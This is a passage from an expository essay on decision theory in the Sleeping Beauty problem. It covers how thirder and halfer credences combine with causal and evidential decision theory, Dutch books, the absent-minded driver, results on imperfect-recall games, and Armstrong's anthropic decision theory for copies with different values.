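She buys whenever x is below q. If she follows EDT, she counts two coupons after tails and one after heads, and her expected gain is

2q(1 − x) − (1 − q)x = 2q − (1 + q)x.

She now buys whenever x is below 2q/(1 + q), where q is 2/3 for a thirder and 1/2 for a halfer.

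| Credence rule | Decision rule | Highest price, in pounds | Result, judged on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | CDT | 2/3 | Buys exactly the coupons worth buying |
| Halfer | CDT | 1/2 | Refuses some coupons worth buying |
| Thirder | EDT | 4/5 | Buys some coupons not worth buying |
| Halfer | EDT | 2/3 | Buys exactly the coupons worth buying |

The last column assumes that Beauty wants the largest expected total, so her best plan on Sunday is to buy whenever the price is below 2/3 of a pound. At 75 pence, a thirder who follows EDT buys anyway and loses an average of 12.5 pence over the experiment, because she counts the extra awakening after tails twice, once in her credence and again in the number of coupons. A halfer who follows CDT doesn't count it at all. A thirder who follows CDT counts it once, in her credence, and a halfer who follows EDT counts it once, in the number of coupons.

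Because a thirder with CDT and a halfer with EDT pay the same prices, nobody could work out Beauty's credence just by watching her bet. Changing her goal does not help. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) has her maximise the growth rate of her wealth, as gamblers do under the Kelly criterion, and concludes in favour of the thirder. Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. Her average logarithmic growth is

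½ log(1 − f) + ½ × 2 log(1 + f),

which is highest when f is 1/3. A Kelly gambler would stake the same fraction on a single even-money bet with a 2/3 chance of winning, so Beauty bets like a thirder. But the 2 in the formula is there because she bets twice after tails, and a halfer who remembers to count both bets will stake the same amount.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) sets out one that Christopher Hitchcock designed against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if it landed heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers all these bets fair, and slightly better terms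 would make her want them. She loses 5 either way, because she pays 25 and receives 20 if the coin lands heads, and pays 35 and receives 30 if it lands tails.

A halfer who follows EDT avoids the sure loss. On waking, she expects to gain 10 from the second bet if the coin landed heads, but to lose 20 if it landed tails, because she would accept the bet on both days. With even credences this is an expected loss of 5, so she refuses. To avoid this problem, Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, constructed another book in which the bookmaker offers the second bet only after telling Beauty that it is Monday. Suppose this bet costs 20 and pays 30 on heads. A Lewisian halfer now has a credence of 2/3 in heads and considers the bet fair, so with Hitchcock's Sunday bet she pays 35 in total and receives 30 however the coin lands. EDT doesn't help her, because she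 is offered the second bet only once. A double halfer still has a credence of 1/2 in heads and refuses the bet.

A Dutch book is evidence of irrationality only if the bookmaker has no information that the agent lacks. Hitchcock illustrated this with an unfair book against thirders. Beauty pays 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on heads, then 20 on Monday for one that returns 30 on tails. She loses 5 however the coin lands. But the bookmaker has to know it is Monday. If he also sold her the second bet on Tuesday, she would make 5 after tails. If Beauty knows that the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Mondays, she can infer the day from the offer, lower her credence in tails to 1/2 and refuse. Hitchcock's test is whether the bookmaker could go through the experiment with Beauty, taking the same drug, and still know when to offer each bet.

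In 2010 Briggs, who named the Halfer Rule, gave a general account of who is safe. Let Cr(W) be the halfer's credence in a world W, N(W) the number of awakenings in it, and X(W) the net payout of one bet there. A halfer who follows EDT multiplies the payout by N(W), and a thirder who follows CDT multiplies the credence by N(W). Both accept a bet when

Σ Cr(W) N(W) X(W) > 0, summed over the worlds.

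Briggs proved that an agent who bets this way is immune to Dutch books, and concluded that halfing belongs with EDT and thirding with CDT. Briggs still objected to halfing because irrelevant information, such as the colour of the paper in Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, can change a halfer's credence. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, explains the thirder's immunity differently, arguing that thirding satisfies the usual Bayesian principles once one represents the problem correctly.

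Briggs also gave a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT, and one can be built with the coupon. On Sunday the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that pays her 70 pence on heads and loses her 60 on tails, then offers her the coupon for 75 pence each time she wakes. She accepts every offer and ends up losing 5 pence on heads and 10 on tails. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends this pairing against Dutch books and the charge of double counting. It traces both objections to a "pragmatist" view, which judges beliefs by whether the actions they lead to meet certain standards. If that view is rejected, the thirder's credence may be defensible as a belief, but a designer who wants the agent to keep to Sunday's plan still has reason to avoid combining it with EDT.

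### Rooms that differ only in colour

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Conitzer's Dutch book against EDT drops this assumption. Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, doesn't remember Monday on Tuesday, and learns only the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes, he offers another bet only if her room is white or black. This bet costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's colour.

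| Coins | Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Gain on Sunday's bet | Gain on later bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | White | Grey | 22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, opposite | White | Black | −20 | 9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, opposite | Black | White | −20 | 9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | Black | Grey | 22 | −24 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four worlds remain, each with a single white awakening, so halfers and thirders agree on a credence of 1/3 in each. If she follows CDT, she expects the bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than its price, so she refuses. If she follows EDT, she takes her acceptance as evidence that she would also accept in a black room, since the two colours play the same part in the experiment. On that assumption, she gains 18 in two of the worlds and loses 24 in the third. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts,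 and by symmetry she accepts in black rooms too.

Her calculation goes wrong because being in a white room rules out the world with a black room and a grey one, which is the only world where accepting in a black room loses money. She therefore counts the gains from black-room bets but not the losses.

The argument requires Beauty's choice in one room to be evidence about her choice in the other, even though she can tell the rooms apart. Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable to deny this. If we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. We could even suppose that a brain scan has shown Beauty that colour has no influence on her decisions. The Dutch book still works if she is only 99 per cent confident that she would choose alike in both rooms. It also works without amnesia, against two women who think alike, wake in separate rooms and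 share a bank account. Two copies of a program that receive slightly different inputs are in a similar position.

One repair is to treat a choice as evidence only about awakenings with exactly the same information. Beauty would then ignore black rooms, calculate 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuse. For the reasons Conitzer gives, this restriction is hard to defend as an account of what her choice is evidence for, but a designer can still build it into the agent's calculations.

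### Additive games

In both the coupon case and these Dutch books, what Beauty gains from one decision does not depend on her other decisions. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls a game additive if it meets two conditions. First, chance alone must determine how often Beauty wakes and what she knows when she does. Second, her total payoff must be the sum of one amount per awakening, each depending only on chance and on what she does at that awakening.

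Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT maximises her ex ante expected payoff in every additive game. Let v be an awakening, r(v) the result of the coin toss that leads to it, and π(v, a) the amount that action a adds to the payoff there. If Beauty takes action a(I) whenever she has information I, her expected total on Sunday is

Σ P(r(v)) π(v, a(I)), summed over all awakenings v and with I the information available at v.

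Each state of information has its own part of this sum, so the best plan maximises each part separately. Now suppose that Beauty wakes with information I. As a thirder, she gives each awakening v that fits this information a credence of P(r(v))/K, where K is the expected number of awakenings with information I. Under CDT she picks the action that maximises

(1/K) Σ P(r(v)) π(v, a), summed over the awakenings with information I.

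Her action does not affect K, so she picks the same action as the best plan.

A halfer who follows CDT gives too little weight to coin results that lead to many awakenings. Suppose pressing Left earns 3 at a heads awakening and pressing Right earns 2 at a tails awakening. The halfer compares 3/2 with 1 and presses Left. On Sunday, however, always pressing Left is worth 3/2, while always pressing Right is worth 2 because it pays twice after tails. If Left earns 5 instead, a thirder who follows EDT compares 5/3 with 2/3 × 4 = 8/3 and presses Right, although Left is now worth 5/2 on Sunday and Right is still worth 2.

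The theorem also protects a thirder who follows CDT from many Dutch books, since refusing every bet is always better than a sure loss. This protection requires that she know from the start which bets the bookmaker will offer, that he offer the same bets whenever she has the same information, and that her choices not affect her later awakenings or the results of other bets. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin 2020) nevertheless presents a book against such an agent in a generalised version of the problem. If both arguments are correct, Korzukhin's case must break one of these conditions. Korzukhin blames CDT, arguing that it lets the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence her decision.

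Conitzer does not think the theorem proves that Beauty's credence should be 1/3. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should act on her present beliefs and need not care about Sunday's total. To find a case where beliefs and actions must match, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the next few moments, so she has no reason to think about her other awakenings. Conitzer suspects, though, that such a restricted case adds little to the original puzzle about belief.

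### Games that require coordination

James Shaw's Waking Game, published in 2013, seems to show that thirders make bad decisions. If a fair coin lands heads, Beauty wakes once and receives $400 for pressing Left or $200 for pressing Right. If it lands tails, she wakes on four days and receives $100 for always pressing Left or $200 for always pressing Right. If she presses different buttons on different days, she receives $200 for pressing Left on Monday or $100 for pressing Right on Monday. She can't randomise, and she is convinced that she presses the same button at all her other awakenings.

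A thirder gives each of the five possible awakenings a credence of 1/5. Suppose she follows CDT. If she assumes that she presses Left at the other awakenings, her expected payoff is $160 for pressing Left now and $180 for pressing Right. If she assumes that she presses Right at the others, it is $180 for Left and $200 for Right. She therefore presses Right every time and receives $200, although always pressing Left would average $250. A halfer gives heads a credence of 1/2, which gives the $400 prize more weight, so she presses Left.

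Conitzer's Three Awakenings game leads to the same kind of failure without a coin toss or a dispute about credence. Beauty wakes three times and receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it every time. Halfers and thirders both give each day a credence of 1/3. Pressing Right today instead of Left raises her payoff from $200 to $300 if she believes she presses Left on the other two days, and from nothing to $100 if she believes she presses Right on them. Under CDT she therefore presses Right all three times and receives $100, half of what she would get by always pressing Left.

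A further variant shows that payoffs are a poor measure of a belief's quality. A biased coin has a 99 per cent chance of starting the Three Awakenings game and a 1 per cent chance of starting a simple game that pays $100 for each press of Left. With the correct credences, Beauty presses Right. If she swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and do better in the Three Awakenings game, which she is almost certainly playing, but her credences would still be wrong.

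These games are not additive, because the value of one press depends on the others. The ban on randomising matters too. If Beauty can press Right with probability p each time, her expected payoff in Three Awakenings is

200 + 300p − 1200p² + 800p³,

which peaks at about $221 when p is about 0.15. If she follows CDT and expects to act this way at her other awakenings, the two buttons are equally good today, so she has no reason to abandon the plan. In the Waking Game the best chance of pressing Right is about 0.09, worth about $252, and a thirder who follows CDT has no reason to abandon that plan either. But always pressing Right remains stable in both games. CDT allows Beauty to stick to the best plan without ensuring that she finds it.

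### The absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver of Piccione and Rubinstein is sitting in a bar, planning his journey home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he ends up in a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. On the road, he won't be able to tell the exits apart.

If the driver can't randomise, he will never get home, and his best plan is to drive past both exits and stay at the motel. But when he reaches an exit with this plan in mind, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice the value of the motel, so he is tempted to change his mind.

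Now let him continue with probability p at each exit. In the bar, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when p, his probability of continuing at each exit, is 2/3. Whether he keeps to this plan on the road depends on his beliefs and on what he assumes about his choice at the other exit.

Generalised thirding extends the thirder's method to agents whose own choices affect where they might be. As *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines it, the agent's credence that it is at a given point is the probability of reaching that point under its plan, divided by the expected number of visits to the information set (the points it cannot tell apart). The driver is sure to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so he expects 5/3 visits.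 His credence that he is at the first exit is therefore 3/5.

Suppose that he pairs this credence with CDT and assumes that he will follow the plan at the other exit. Leaving now is worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If he continues and this is the first exit, he will reach the second one and follow his plan there, which is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. If this is already the second exit, continuing is worth 1. On average, it is worth

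3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Generalised double halving assigns probabilities to complete courses of events. The agent takes the probability of each course that passes through its information set and divides it by the probability of reaching that set. Extra visits to the set make no difference. The driver is certain to reach an exit, so he divides by 1, and the probabilities remain 1 − p for the dangerous area, p(1 − p) for home and p² for the motel. If he follows EDT, he assumes that he will use the same p at both exits. His expected payoff is then 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, and he again chooses p = 2/3.

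Pairing either credence rule with the other decision rule leads the driver to depart from his plan. Suppose he keeps the thirder's credence of 3/5 but assumes that whatever chance he chooses now will also apply at any later exit. He will then want to continue with a probability of only 1/3. Adopting that probability changes his credence about where he is, so he has to recalculate. His choice is stable only if he continues with probability 4/9, which has an expected value of 32/27, or about 1.19, when calculated in the bar. A halfer who follows CDT instead continues more often than he planned. If he divides the probability of each course of events equally among its exits, his credence in being at the first is 2/3, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and leaving worth 4/3.

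Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, review a symposium on the example. Aumann, Hart and Perry argued there that the driver can control only what he does at his current exit, which leads to the plan made in the bar. Lipman described the approach on which the driver's choice also covers later exits, which leads to 4/9. Grove and Halpern noticed that even a driver who keeps to the best plan seems to value it differently on the road. With a thirder's credences, he now values the journey at 8/5, so he would refuse 4/3 to give it up. Under double halving, the value stays at 4/3. An agent that uses thirding with CDT can therefore choose well between acts and still misjudge what the whole problem is worth.

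Piccione and Rubinstein favour no solution. They object that a driver who knows he will soon face identical circumstances has little reason to treat a change of mind as a single exception. They imagine a program that calculates what he should do at each exit, then lets him accept the answer or replace the program with one that always continues with some other fixed probability. If the answer is 2/3, he will sometimes want to replace the program.

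But the option to replace the program changes the problem, because the replacement is still running at the next exit and so acts as a kind of memory. Suppose the alternative is to continue with probability 1/3. A driver who switches to it a quarter of the time, whenever he has the choice, can expect 11/8, slightly more than 4/3. So the fact that he wants to depart from the original plan once he has this option doesn't count against that plan. A designer who lets an agent edit its own policy has to treat the edits as possible actions when working out the best plan.

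### The general result

The driver's problem is one case covered by a theorem that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2022, building on Piccione and Rubinstein's work. As Tewolde and colleagues report it, the theorem applies to every finite decision problem in which a single agent may forget things and may randomise. Any plan that is best ex ante is an equilibrium for EDT with generalised double halving, which means that at any information set the agent reaches, it cannot expect to do better by changing what it does throughout that set while keeping its behaviour elsewhere the same. Every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium for CDT with generalised thirding, where the agent considers changing only its present act.

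The EDT result holds because an agent's behaviour within an information set does not affect its chance of reaching that set. Dividing by that chance therefore leaves the ex ante ranking of its options unchanged.

For CDT, suppose the agent becomes very slightly more likely to take a certain action each time it visits the set. The chance that this alters two visits in the same run is negligible, so the effect on the ex ante payoff is the sum of the effects of altering each visit alone. That sum equals the expected gain that CDT with generalised thirding assigns to a single change, multiplied by the expected number of visits. If the plan is already the best, no small shift towards another action can improve it, so no single change looks worthwhile to an agent using CDT with generalised thirding. In an additive game the effects add up exactly, however large the shift, so CDT with thirding leads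 to the best plan.

An example from Tewolde and colleagues shows that the converse of the theorem is false. An agent chooses L, C or R. After L it faces the same choice again, without remembering the first. After R it chooses X or Y, without remembering how it got there. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, the sequence R, Y pays 1, and everything else pays nothing. The best plan is to choose L or R with equal probability, and X after R, for an average of 5/4. An agent that plans to choose C, and X if it ever reaches the second choice, gets nothing. Under CDT it has no reason to change, because no single different choice would earn anything. An EDT agent rejects that plan but can still settle on R followed by Y, which pays 1. To reach 5/4 from there, it would have to change its behaviour at two information sets together.

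If no information set can come up twice in the same run, the two credence rules agree, and so do the two kinds of equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends both kinds of equilibrium to games with several players. The version of EDT used here assumes that the agent's choice gives it no evidence about what it does with different information, and this restriction avoids the problem in Conitzer's coloured rooms example.

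Double halving still gives strange credences, but EDT compensates for them. In the case where Beauty sees one of two coins each day, seeing heads gives her a credence of 1/3 under the Halfer Rule that the coins match. Suppose somebody then offers her, for x pounds, a coupon that pays 1 pound if they match. With EDT she counts two coupons if both coins landed heads and one otherwise, so her expected gain is ⅓ × 2(1 − x) − ⅔x. She will therefore pay up to half a pound, which is the right price, but an agent that reported its credence to its operators would still report 1/3.

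### Predictors and imperfect copies

The theorem assumes that every instance of the agent follows exactly the same policy. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far one can relax this assumption. They start with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is empty otherwise. CDT ordinarily favours taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

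But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be in the simulation. If the agent's credence in that is 1/2, CDT recommends taking only the closed box. Doing so would put $1 million in the box if the agent is simulated and give up $1,000 if it is real, so the expected advantage is $499,500.

Suppose the predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time, because it simulates the agent after tails and fills the box at random after heads. The agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, as Beauty does, and a thirder's credence that it is in a simulation is 1/3. Taking one box still does much better than taking both.

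Cooper and colleagues also consider a woman whose twin reasons much as she does but less decisively. If the woman cooperates with probability p, the twin does so with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The twin thus behaves like someone who runs three simulations of the woman, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. The twin makes two choices in the example, so there are six simulated choices for each real one. The woman should therefore have a credence of 1/7 that she is making her own choice, and with that credence CDT supports the plan she would have made beforehand.

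The method works more widely if the agent treats anything that depends on its policy as a partial copy of itself. Cooper and colleagues show that CDT can then support the best plan whenever the partial copies' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. If their behaviour can jump, as when a predictor responds only once a probability crosses some threshold, then in some cases no reasonable rule for self-locating credence will make CDT support the best plan.

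### Which pairings are safe

In an additive game with exact copies, a designer can use thirding with CDT and let each instance decide for itself. Double halving with EDT works equally well there if each instance treats its choice as evidence only about instances with exactly the same information. Halfing with CDT and thirding with EDT are unsafe even for a single coupon.

When the value of one act depends on what other instances do, the designer should first find the best plan, including any randomising, and give it to every instance. Either safe pairing will then let an instance check the plan and keep to it, but an instance that has to find its own plan could settle on a bad one. Finding the best plan can take a lot of computation. Which plan is best also depends on how much the instances care about one another's gains, and so far we have simply added up the money.

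## Choosing a policy from how copies value one another

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) is Armstrong's method for choosing an act without first settling the agent's credence about where it is. It uses only premises that halfers and thirders share, and it has four steps:

1. Take the probability of each world as an outsider would judge it. A fair coin has a probability of 1/2.
2. State what each copy values, including how much it values gains to the other copies.
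3. Find the joint decisions that the copies could make. Identical copies will all buy the coupon or all refuse it, so their decisions are linked.
4. Choose the joint decision with the highest expected utility.

In the comments on the 2017 post *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong calls ADT a fragment of UDT applied to anthropic problems. Most of ADT's distinctive results come from the second step. Identical copies can still want different things, just as two nationalists can both believe in "my country right or wrong" and fight on opposite sides. If each copy of Beauty wants everything for herself, the copies disagree about who should get the money.

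### Three principles

Armstrong supports the method for identical copies with three principles, listed from the most intuitive to the least.

Anthropic diachronic consistency means that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its later self will forget the commitment or have different preferences. A person might put money in escrow or make a public promise, and a program with access to its own code could rewrite that code. On Sunday, Beauty can commit both of her later selves to a decision, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, who won't remember the commitment.

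Under the principle of irrelevant outside details, agents should decide alike in two problems with identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, even if the problems have different histories. Suppose a second drug erased Beauty's memories of everything before Monday but left her knowledge and preferences intact. Armstrong thinks she should not pay to have those memories back while she decides, since they contain no useful information. The incubator problem requires this principle because nobody existed beforehand to make a commitment. With it, one can imagine that the machine copied an original person into the rooms, and apply the policy that this person would have chosen.

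The principle of "irrelevant inside details" covers copies whose aims conflict. If two situations have the same set-up and the same possible linked decisions, and each of those decisions gives every agent the same utility in both situations, then the agents should decide the same way in both. A causal decision theorist can object that talking about linked decisions already assumes something close to evidential decision theory (EDT). Armstrong replies that only selfish agents need the principle, and that they would all gain if everyone followed it, so they can think of it as a deal.

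### What the coupon is worth

If Beauty cares only about an impersonal goal, such as making paperclips or enriching shareholders, money from either awakening serves it equally well. Sunday's original calculation therefore applies, and she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. The price is the same if she wants the largest total welfare, whether for everybody or only for her copies. She can even be selfish towards outsiders, wanting a chocolate bar for herself rather than for Cinderella, provided she doesn't mind which Beauty eats it. A complete altruist would also count the bookmaker's losses, so Armstrong has a non-conscious machine sell the coupons.

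The price falls if Beauty cares about the average welfare of her copies. After tails, two copies each gain 1 − x, and the average is also 1 − x. Her expected utility on Sunday is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

so she pays at most half a pound, as a halfer who follows CDT would. Averaging over one's own awakenings may seem an odd thing to want, but Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, describes a case where it makes sense. Beauty takes her winnings in chocolate and eats it at once. When she wakes a week after the experiment, the drug has left her with the memory of only one awakening, however the coin fell. If what she values is remembering the pleasure, a second helping after tails adds nothing.

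The averaging price also depends on who else is included in the average. Suppose Beauty cares equally about N bystanders, who exist whatever the coin does and have no stake in the bet. After tails, the copies' total gain of 2(1 − x) is spread over 2 + N people. After heads, the loss of x is spread over 1 + N. She breaks even when

2(1 − x)/(2 + N) = x/(1 + N), which gives x = 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N).

With no bystanders, the price is 1/2. One bystander raises it to 4/7, or about 57 pence, and ten raise it to about 65 pence. As N grows, the price approaches 2/3, because adding one more person hardly changes the size of a large population, so using the average gives almost the same result as using the total.

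Armstrong compares this with the dependence of SSA on its reference class, and in this example the two match exactly. If Beauty uses SSA and her class contains N observers besides her copies, her credence in tails is also 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N). When N is 2, it is 3/5, the credence that Beauty and the Prince share once they pool all their awakenings. An averaging agent therefore has to decide whose welfare counts, much as a user of SSA has to decide who belongs in the class. The averaging agent's decision is easier to understand as a decision about values, since people do disagree about whose welfare matters. It's still strange that the price of a coupon depends on people the bet cannot affect.

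### Two kinds of selfishness

In 2011 Armstrong argued that selfish copies should pay only half a pound. A selfish Beauty loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails, and she does not care what the other copy receives. An averaging Beauty gets the same utilities, so the two should act alike according to an early form of the principle of irrelevant inside details.

Beluga, a forum writer, disagreed in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* and argued for 2/3. Beluga imagines that a gnome has been sitting in each of the incubator's two cells since before the toss. A human is certain to appear in a given gnome's cell after tails, but has only an even chance of appearing there after heads. A gnome that sees a human should therefore have a credence of 2/3 in tails, by ordinary conditioning. If it adopts the human's selfish aims, it will recommend paying up to 2/3 of a pound, and Beluga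 sees no reason for the human to ignore this advice.

The same reasoning gives bad advice to altruists. If the human wants to maximise total welfare, the gnome counts two purchases after tails and recommends paying up to 4/5, the price that a thirder who follows EDT pays. A comment on the post attributes the error to ignoring the gnome left in an empty cell after heads. If that gnome also cares about total welfare, it cares about the money lost in the other cell, and a policy for both gnomes has to include that loss. When the aims are selfish, the gnome in the empty cell has nobody to care about, so ignoring it does no harm.

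Armstrong's 2017 paper accepts both prices and connects them with different meanings of "selfish". It calls the copies Beauty and Snow White. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own physical continuation, so she is indifferent to a world in which Snow White exists instead of her. A psychologically selfish Beauty identifies with whoever has her mind. If only Snow White exists, she values Snow White's gains as her own, but if both exist, she cares only about herself. A psychologically selfish person would happily use a teleporter that destroys the original body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while a physically selfish person might refuse.

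The table shows how Beauty values each outcome if every copy buys the coupon.

| World | Probability | Total welfare | Average welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected utility | | 1 − (3/2)x | ½ − x | ½ − (3/4)x | ½ − x |
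| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The psychologically selfish column is identical to the averaging column, so the principle of irrelevant inside details applies directly. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is half that of the agent who wants the largest total. Armstrong argues that rescaling utility does not change decisions, so these two should also act alike. This step is less secure, and a strict reader of the principle could reject it, because the two agents' utilities match only on average and differ in the individual heads worlds.

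The factor of two matters when an agent has mixed motives. If Beauty gives equal weight to psychological selfishness and total welfare, her expected utility is proportional to 3/2 − (5/2)x, so she pays up to 60 pence. With physical selfishness in place of total welfare, she pays up to about 57 pence.

| What the agent values | Highest price | Principles needed for Beauty | Principles needed for the incubator |
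|---|---|---|---|
| An impersonal goal or total welfare | 2/3 | Consistency | Consistency and outside details |
| Average welfare of the copies | 1/2 | Consistency | Consistency and outside details |
| Itself, physically | 2/3 | Consistency and inside details | All three |
| Itself, psychologically | 1/2 | Consistency and inside details | All three |

The selfish results are therefore the weakest. Commenters on the 2011 post raised problems with the principle early on. One of them, Manfred, argued that its original wording would let someone get a different price by rearranging the copies into different worlds, so Armstrong added the condition that the set-up must be the same.

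In the first of two further cases Dai raised, the incubator's machine tells a selfish person that she is in Room 1 and offers her a coupon that pays 1 pound on heads. Before she knew her room, she would have planned to pay up to 2/3 of a pound for it if she turned out to be in Room 1, since after tails she had an even chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing. Once she knows, she will pay only 1/2. Armstrong accepts this result. Learning her location changes what a selfish agent wants, so she must either stick to a commitment she no longer likes or let others exploit the change.

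In Dai's other case, an experimenter tosses a coin in private, tells 99 people the true result and tells one person the opposite. You hear "heads". It seems obvious that you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. But if a selfish agent acts as if she averages only over the people she might be, those who heard "heads", she pays at most 50 cents. Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives 99 cents. Dai pointed out that averaging over everyone would also give 2/3 in the Room 1 case, where Armstrong's answer was 1/2. Armstrong's only further reply, a preliminary one, was that a narrower average must account for people being much more likely to hear "heads" when the coin lands heads. Selfish agents therefore seem to need something like a reference class after all. A designer can avoid the problem by specifying how much the copies should value one another.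 Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable notion, because an agent that could change its definition of "selfish" would have reason to.

### Copies that are not identical

Two programs with slightly different preferences cannot assume that they will decide alike. For such cases, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility assuming the linking holds.

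The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between a linking that confirms itself and one that does not. Two players can each cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. If two identical players believe they will choose alike, both cooperate and the belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, each expects to do best by defecting, so both defect and the belief is false.

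Armstrong applies this to two agents who serve the same impersonal goal. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence more than its face value. Suppose the price is 60 pence. An agent who ignores the other's purchase expects to lose 10 pence, or 5 if she likes the colour, so she refuses to buy. If she assumes that they will decide alike, she expects a gain of 10 pence for their shared goal, even without the bonus for colour, so she buys. Both agents reason this way whatever their tastes, so they do decide alike.

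At 68 pence the assumption fails. Buying has an expected loss of 2 pence for the cause, so an agent with no interest in the colour refuses, while the bonus is enough to persuade one who likes it to buy. If both agents assumed that they would act alike, their different tastes would therefore lead them to act differently. If neither assumes this, both refuse. In general, the assumption is safe when the price is below 2/3 of a pound, where both agents buy, or more than 5 pence above it, where both refuse.

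This extension is incomplete because agents that differ may be able to link their decisions in several ways and prefer different ones. For example, an agent who likes the colour may want a rule that covers higher prices, and it is unclear whether the agents should settle on a rule before or after they learn their own tastes. They are in effect bargaining without being able to talk. Armstrong says that ADT needs a fair or agreed method of dividing the gains, but he assumes that one exists and doesn't supply it. He therefore offers the extension as a practical proposal and doesn't claim that rationality requires it. The gap doesn't affect exact copies, since none of them can expect to gain at another's expense by following the same policy, but a designer of agents whose copies will diverge has to add a bargaining rule.

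### The philosopher's bets

In Armstrong's version of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, the smaller universe contains a trillion observers and one presumptuous philosopher. The larger universe contains a trillion trillion trillion observers and a trillion trillion such philosophers, who all reason alike.

A philosopher who wants the largest total welfare will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even if his credence in each universe is 1/2. He does so because he values the winnings of all the trillion trillion philosophers who win the same bet if he is right, whereas only one philosopher loses if he is wrong. A selfish philosopher knows that his decision is linked to the others' but doesn't care about their winnings, so Armstrong has him bet at even odds. If some philosophers are selfish and others altruistic, the two groups' decisions are not linked,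 because the groups would bet differently even if they all believed in the linking.

The even odds apply only to psychological selfishness. If we extend the comparison of Beauty and Snow White to this case, a physically selfish philosopher is indifferent to nearly all the small universes, because the philosopher in them is somebody else. He therefore bets at the same extreme odds as the altruist.

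Armstrong argues that the altruist's bet is no stranger than any other gamble with a small probability of an enormous payoff. That explains why the altruist makes the bet, but many people find such gambles hard to accept too. The altruist will still bet against strong experimental evidence, exactly as a follower of SIA would.

### Doomsday as a preference

The Doomsday argument reappears in ADT as a feature of averaging. In Neal's example, there are 100 billion humans if we die out soon and 100 trillion if we survive, each with a probability of 1/2. Suppose an agent who cares about average welfare can choose between a coupon that pays a pound if humanity survives and one that pays a pound if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. The survival coupon pays only in the large population, where a pound adds very little to the average. The coin coupon may pay in the small population, where a pound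 adds a thousand times as much. She therefore values the coin coupon about 500 times as much, although each coupon has an even chance of paying.

Someone who thought she was maximising total welfare would draw the wrong conclusion from this. Let p be her real credence in survival, Ω the large population and ω the small one. As *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* calculates, her bets would suggest a credence in survival of

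(p/Ω) / [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω].

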